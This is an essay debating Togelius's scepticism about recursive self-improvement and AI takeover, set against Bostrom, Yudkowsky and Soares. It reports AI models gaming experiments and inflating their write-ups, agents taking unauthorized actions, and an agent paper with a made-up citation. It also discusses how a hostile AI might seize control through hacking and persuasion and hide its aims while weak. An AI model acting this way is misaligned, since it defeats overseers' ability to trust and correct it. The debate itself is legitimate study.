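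Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound extremely rapidly, but her calculation also implies that returns may diminish steeply. Ten times the labor yields only twice the progress. The labor has to keep growing faster than it used to just to maintain that pace, and it would have to grow faster still to produce an explosion.

Progress can also speed up without AI improving AI. The research group Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved roughly two to three times as fast as others, which looks like the effect of one good idea. On Epoch AI's own index, the best models have improved at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. METR's figures include models that Anthropic had not released, which may explain part of the difference.

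*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI's November follow-up to its September report, measured whether agents finish the work researchers give them. According to The Rundown AI, the estimated share of tasks agents completed unaided rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices of task may explain some of the rise. Success varied a lot with the type of work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (the running of finished models).

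These numbers show that AI is doing a growing share of the work of building AI. They are weaker evidence about whether agents have the ideas that make the next model better. OpenAI's interviewees credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, a model from earlier in the autumn, but said the company's coding agent helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

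*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of invention by Epoch AI, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked them to invent a better training method. Epoch compared their results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. In that method, an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. After adjusting for slower training, Epoch found that Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and that Fable 5 found no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were.

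Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did not match the paper even though they had probably seen it in training. This suggests that having a good idea and carrying it out are both bottlenecks. Of these results, this is the strongest evidence against an imminent explosion, but it covers only one invention, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released better models.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Technical primer* of November 2026 that people often use "recursive self-improvement" to mean the full automation of AI research, with no human intervention. According to AISI, people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Recursive self-improvement in this strict sense has therefore not started. AI systems do already help people build better AI systems, which is a looser sense of the term, but nobody has shown that this process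 will keep accelerating.

### Superintelligence without an explosion

Slow recursive improvement would not rule out superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues list recursive improvement as one of four possible routes to it; the others include making existing kinds of system larger and finding a new paradigm for AI. Togelius could therefore be right to doubt an explosion, and machines could still overtake people at nearly everything over decades. He could also be partly wrong, if AI became explosively better at AI research but not at much else.

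In 2023, Togelius wrote that AI almost completely lacked the abilities a self-improving system would need. He conceded much more about AI improving AI in his November 2026 advice to young researchers. He wrote that an agent can take an idea, or even come up with one when asked, and return a finished paper that would once have been a respectable first paper from a doctoral student. Because his own field is AI, he was describing AI that does AI research. He thinks agents will probably be much better at designing and running complex research next year, "and then next year again".

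Togelius does not concede that the improvements will compound. The papers he describes make incremental progress on minor problems, and a thousand of them might not add up to one important new training method. He also warns of "understanding debt", which builds up when researchers hand so much work to agents that they no longer understand their own projects and start giving worse instructions. This would slow a loop in which people choose the questions. It would matter much less if agents could choose good questions themselves, but the dull papers suggest they can't yet.

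## Whether greater intelligence would bring control over the world

In April 2023, Togelius proposed that the video game Elden Ring was as serious a threat to humanity as superintelligent AI. He pointed out that millions of people had installed the game, which takes up about 50 gigabytes and is so complex that nobody understands all of it. It can read and write files on their machines and communicate over the internet. It is full of violence and vengeful gods, and many of its characters would willingly kill everyone. He asked why anyone should expect other software to take over the world when nobody expects Elden Ring to do so.

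He considered three answers:

- Elden Ring is not AI. Togelius replied that "AI" is the name of a research field, which got it from a workshop in 1956, and not a kind of thing. The language model GPT-4, the image generator Stable Diffusion and the Go program AlphaGo had little in common beyond gradient descent.
- The danger comes from systems that have goals, modify themselves and spread over the internet. He knew of no AI system that did so in any way that Elden Ring didn't. AlphaGo had a goal, but only to win at Go.
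- The danger comes from future systems that are intelligent. Togelius thought this answer relied entirely on the word. People call a future system "intelligent" and then assume that it could improve itself, trick its makers and kill everyone, without evidence for any of these abilities.

If people dropped the word, as he proposed, they would also have to say which systems could trick humans and which ones want anything at all, and to answer the question "how is our society constructed so as to be so easily destroyed?" He had not seen an argument for AI doom that held up without the word.

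These are reasonable questions, but the comparison with Elden Ring shows only that size, complexity and violent content don't make software dangerous, which few people worried about AI had claimed. Elden Ring is harmless because it can't write programs, make plans or persuade people to do things. Someone could worry about software that can do these things without using the word "intelligence".

### The smartest person you know

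Togelius also used his thought experiment about the smartest person you know, sped up tenfold, to argue that intelligence does not bring power. He wrote that nothing about this person would make it possible to take over the world and kill all humans, because "that's not how society works." He asked readers whether the most powerful people on earth would also score highest on an IQ test.

The most intelligent people clearly aren't the most powerful, but people differ from one another much less than a superintelligence would differ from all of them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned against picturing such a machine as a clever but nerdy human. He thought the gap might be more like the one between an average person and a beetle. Beetles have no say in where people build roads, even though no individual road builder is especially powerful. Togelius would object that this comparison depends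 on the single scale of intelligence he rejects. It doesn't need one, though, because humans are ahead of beetles in every ability that matters for building a road.

Togelius also cited the history of computing. Software has beaten people at calculating, counting and searching databases for decades. In the 1950s people called basic symbol manipulation "intelligence", and some worried that machines would supersede them. He wrote that nobody now worries that Excel will take over the world, perhaps because it already has, in the sense that it is on billions of computers. These examples show that a machine can be superhuman at something without gaining any power from it. They aren't much evidence about a machine that is superhuman at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, since Excel does none of these.

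### From ability to control

Bostrom named six concrete abilities that would help a machine gain power: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. One ability can lead to another. A machine good at hacking can acquire computing power, and one good at making money can pay people to do physical work. With a large enough lead, a machine would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could dominate the world completely.

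Bostrom needed two further ideas to explain why a superintelligence would try to take control. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different final goals call for many of the same subgoals. In his best-known example, a machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would make more of them if it kept running, kept its goal and controlled more resources. People might switch it off, and they use resources that could become paperclips, so it would have reasons to remove them even without hating them. While it was still weak, it would also have a reason to behave well, so early good behavior would be poor evidence of good intentions.

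Neither idea shows that anyone will build such a machine. The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that intelligence and a strange goal can coexist. Instrumental convergence is most convincing for a machine with an open-ended goal. Controlling the world would do little to help a machine with a limited task, such as booking a flight.

According to Amore, Togelius objected in his book that "building agentic systems is a choice" and that someone would have to put such a system in charge of nuclear weapons. The machine Bostrom describes would not need anyone to put it in charge, because it would use its other abilities to get what it needed. But Bostrom's argument assumes that software that pursues goals has been built, so it loses its premise if people can simply decline to build it.

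Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the choice is harder than this. Developers train an AI rather than writing its goals into it, and training that rewards success at long, difficult tasks also rewards planning and persistence. On this view, a system "wants" something if it reliably steers toward it, as a chess program defends its queen without feeling anything. The goals that training produces may also differ from those the developers intended. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for sugar, which supplied energy, but people later invented sweeteners with no calories.

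They use chess again to answer Togelius's demand for details about the takeover. You cannot predict which moves the best chess program will make against you, because if you could, you would play as well as it does, but you can safely predict that you will lose. That prediction holds when both sides start with the same pieces, but a beginner can beat the best program if the program starts with only a king. People currently own the data centers, the power stations and the armies, so a hostile AI would start at a severe disadvantage, though how severe depends partly on how much access people give it.

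### What has changed since 2023

Companies have since chosen to build agentic systems. In late 2026, AI agents pursue the goals people assign them over long tasks, often finishing software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the leading AI companies' code. In *Where we're at*, Togelius (2026) described asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to come up with an idea for a paper about AI in games, run the experiments and write it up, all without interrupting him. About an hour later he had a dull but complete paper, which he thought had a decent chance of getting into several conferences in his field.

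So one of his 2023 premises is out of date. An agent that picks its own research question and works toward a finished paper has a goal in a way that Elden Ring does not, even if a person assigned the goal. The point that "AI" covers unrelated methods is also much weaker now. GPT-4 and AlphaGo were very different, but many people now worry about one specific kind of system, a language model that can run code and use other software.

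In 2026, AI agents have also sometimes taken actions that nobody authorized, in one case affecting another company. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026), which Togelius co-wrote, says it is misleading to describe this as AI going rogue. It argues that AI agents lack the intentions of human agents, and that the company that trained the models to be persistent and then supervised them poorly is responsible for what they do, not the agents themselves. It compares the behavior to that of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that can also perform its task in ways its designers did not intend.

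That is a sensible view of who is to blame, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument is about what a system does, not what it intends. Hattiangadi and colleagues write that the models "predictably persisted". A Roomba is safe mainly because it can only vacuum, but if persistence is predictable, a more capable system might persist in something more harmful, with or without intentions.

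### A hundred thousand copies

Togelius's thought experiment involves only one exceptional person, but people can copy software. Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of an AI that is as good as a skilled professional and works ten times as fast. In one year, the copies would do 100,000 × 10 = 1,000,000 person-years of work. No copy would have to be smarter than the person he imagined. The copies could all work toward the same goal, and the company would not have to recruit or train them one by one.

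Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, means something similar by "geniuses in a data center". AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* quotes the phrase as an example of the sublime imagery AI companies use.

A million workers is a lot, but it isn't obviously enough to rule the world. The Apollo program employed about 400,000 people at its peak and put astronauts on the Moon, but Walmart employs about 2.1 million and still has to obey the law. Even fast thinkers would spend much of their time waiting, because factories take time to build, and a clinical trial that has to follow patients for two years takes two years however many copies work on it. Copies of one model are also likely to share its blind spots, so 100,000 of them may miss the same mistake.

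Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader version of this reply in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks, which would include gaining control of a country.

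Some of these delays would slow a useful AI more than a hostile one. A hospital might spend years deciding whether to adopt an AI system, but a hostile AI that broke into its computers would not wait for approval. Experiments and construction would slow both. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to get around its lack of hands by paying or persuading people to work for it. Whether it could take control therefore depends mostly on how much it could achieve through money, persuasion and hacking before people noticed and stopped it. Nobody has good evidence about this for a system much more capable than today's. Togelius's thought experiment is poor evidence either way, because it considers one genius, who can't do everything that a million coordinated workers can.

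### The cult of Gai

In *The Cult of Gai*, Togelius imagines a cult that believes a deity called Gai will soon appear and destroy humanity. The followers believe that nobody can control or contain Gai because Gai is too smart, and they see omens in every new technology. Outsiders tell them that all previous doomsday cults were wrong, and that the gods of those cults looked suspiciously like products of their time. The outsiders say that warlike societies had warrior gods and this one worships smartness, but the followers are not persuaded.

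The satire contains a serious argument. Predictions of the end of the world have a terrible record, so a new one deserves suspicion, especially when it flatters the people making it. Software engineers may well overestimate how much power intelligence brings. Believers who treat every new AI model as a sign that the end is coming should be able to say what evidence would count against their view.

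But the failure of earlier prophecies doesn't show whether this one is true. The older cults relied on revelation, whereas Bostrom gives reasons that people can check and dispute, as Togelius does elsewhere. A bad motive for holding a belief doesn't make it false. The record is also biased, because nobody would be left to write down a correct prediction of human extinction. Anyone looking back will therefore find that all such predictions failed, however large the danger was.

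The cult's leader is more than 99% sure of doom, and Togelius is now about as confident that it won't happen. Hattiangadi and colleagues write that any rational estimate of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, should be minuscule. Their main reason is that nobody knows how to build AGI, and they think there is no evidence that AI systems will soon figure out how. They call the claim that today's leading models are on the verge of AGI "highly uncertain". That uncertainty would be a reason not to be 99% sure of disaster, but it is a poor reason to put the chance near zero.

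### His conclusions for policy

Togelius's first recommendation is to talk about concrete capabilities. In January 2025, he asked people to replace "AGI" with a more precise term every time they used it, and to say which parts of the world a capability would affect. He praised Amodei for doing this in an essay on "powerful AI", probably *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Amodei discussed particular fields in detail and admitted which ones he knew little about.

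In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier" to avoid catastrophe. In November he proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training, though he opposed a general pause. Being concrete about AI evidently doesn't lead everyone to Togelius's conclusions.

His second recommendation is not to restrict who may develop AI. In his November 2023 post, Togelius considered a proposal to limit models with more than a certain number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. He argued that developers could get around it by using many small models that communicate, or by storing information as ordinary text. More generally, he argued that if a law restricted one technique, researchers would get the same capability from another. He wanted governments to ban any attempt to regulate large models, arguing that freedom of speech includes "freedom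 to compute". He also suspected that some AI companies encouraged fears of extinction because regulation would hurt their competitors.

Togelius is right that a parameter limit would become outdated. But a law could be limited to the few companies that can afford to train the most capable models, without anyone inspecting people's laptops. It would work as long as training those models stayed expensive. If a cheaper method appeared, governments would face the choice he describes between giving up control and monitoring everyone's computers.

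In his book, Togelius instead wants AI research "conducted openly and transparently", as Amore quotes him. He thinks society will be safer if as many people as possible can use, understand and contribute to AI, and he expects AI-based defenses to be the best protection against AI hacking. Openness makes sense if the main danger is a few companies holding too much power. But Yudkowsky and Soares think that anyone who builds a superintelligence will kill everyone, so in their view openness would only increase the number of people who could do it.

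NYU Tandon reports that Togelius worries more about people handing over their thinking than about machines seizing power. In November 2026, he endorsed the saying that "you can outsource thinking but not understanding", and advised young researchers against handing as much of their work as possible to agents. He admitted that he had half-finished projects he would probably never publish, because he was not ready to do the work to understand them. If people stop understanding the systems they rely on, they could lose control of them even without a takeover.

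His experiment in May was a small example. Togelius told his colleagues that he could find no major errors in the agent's paper. One of them, Peter Mawhorter, skimmed it and found a citation to an article that does not exist, statistics that were close to impossible given the paper's own numbers, and claims that one of its figures contradicted. Mawhorter mixed these into a list of eighteen flaws, most of which he had made up, to show how much work checking them all would take.
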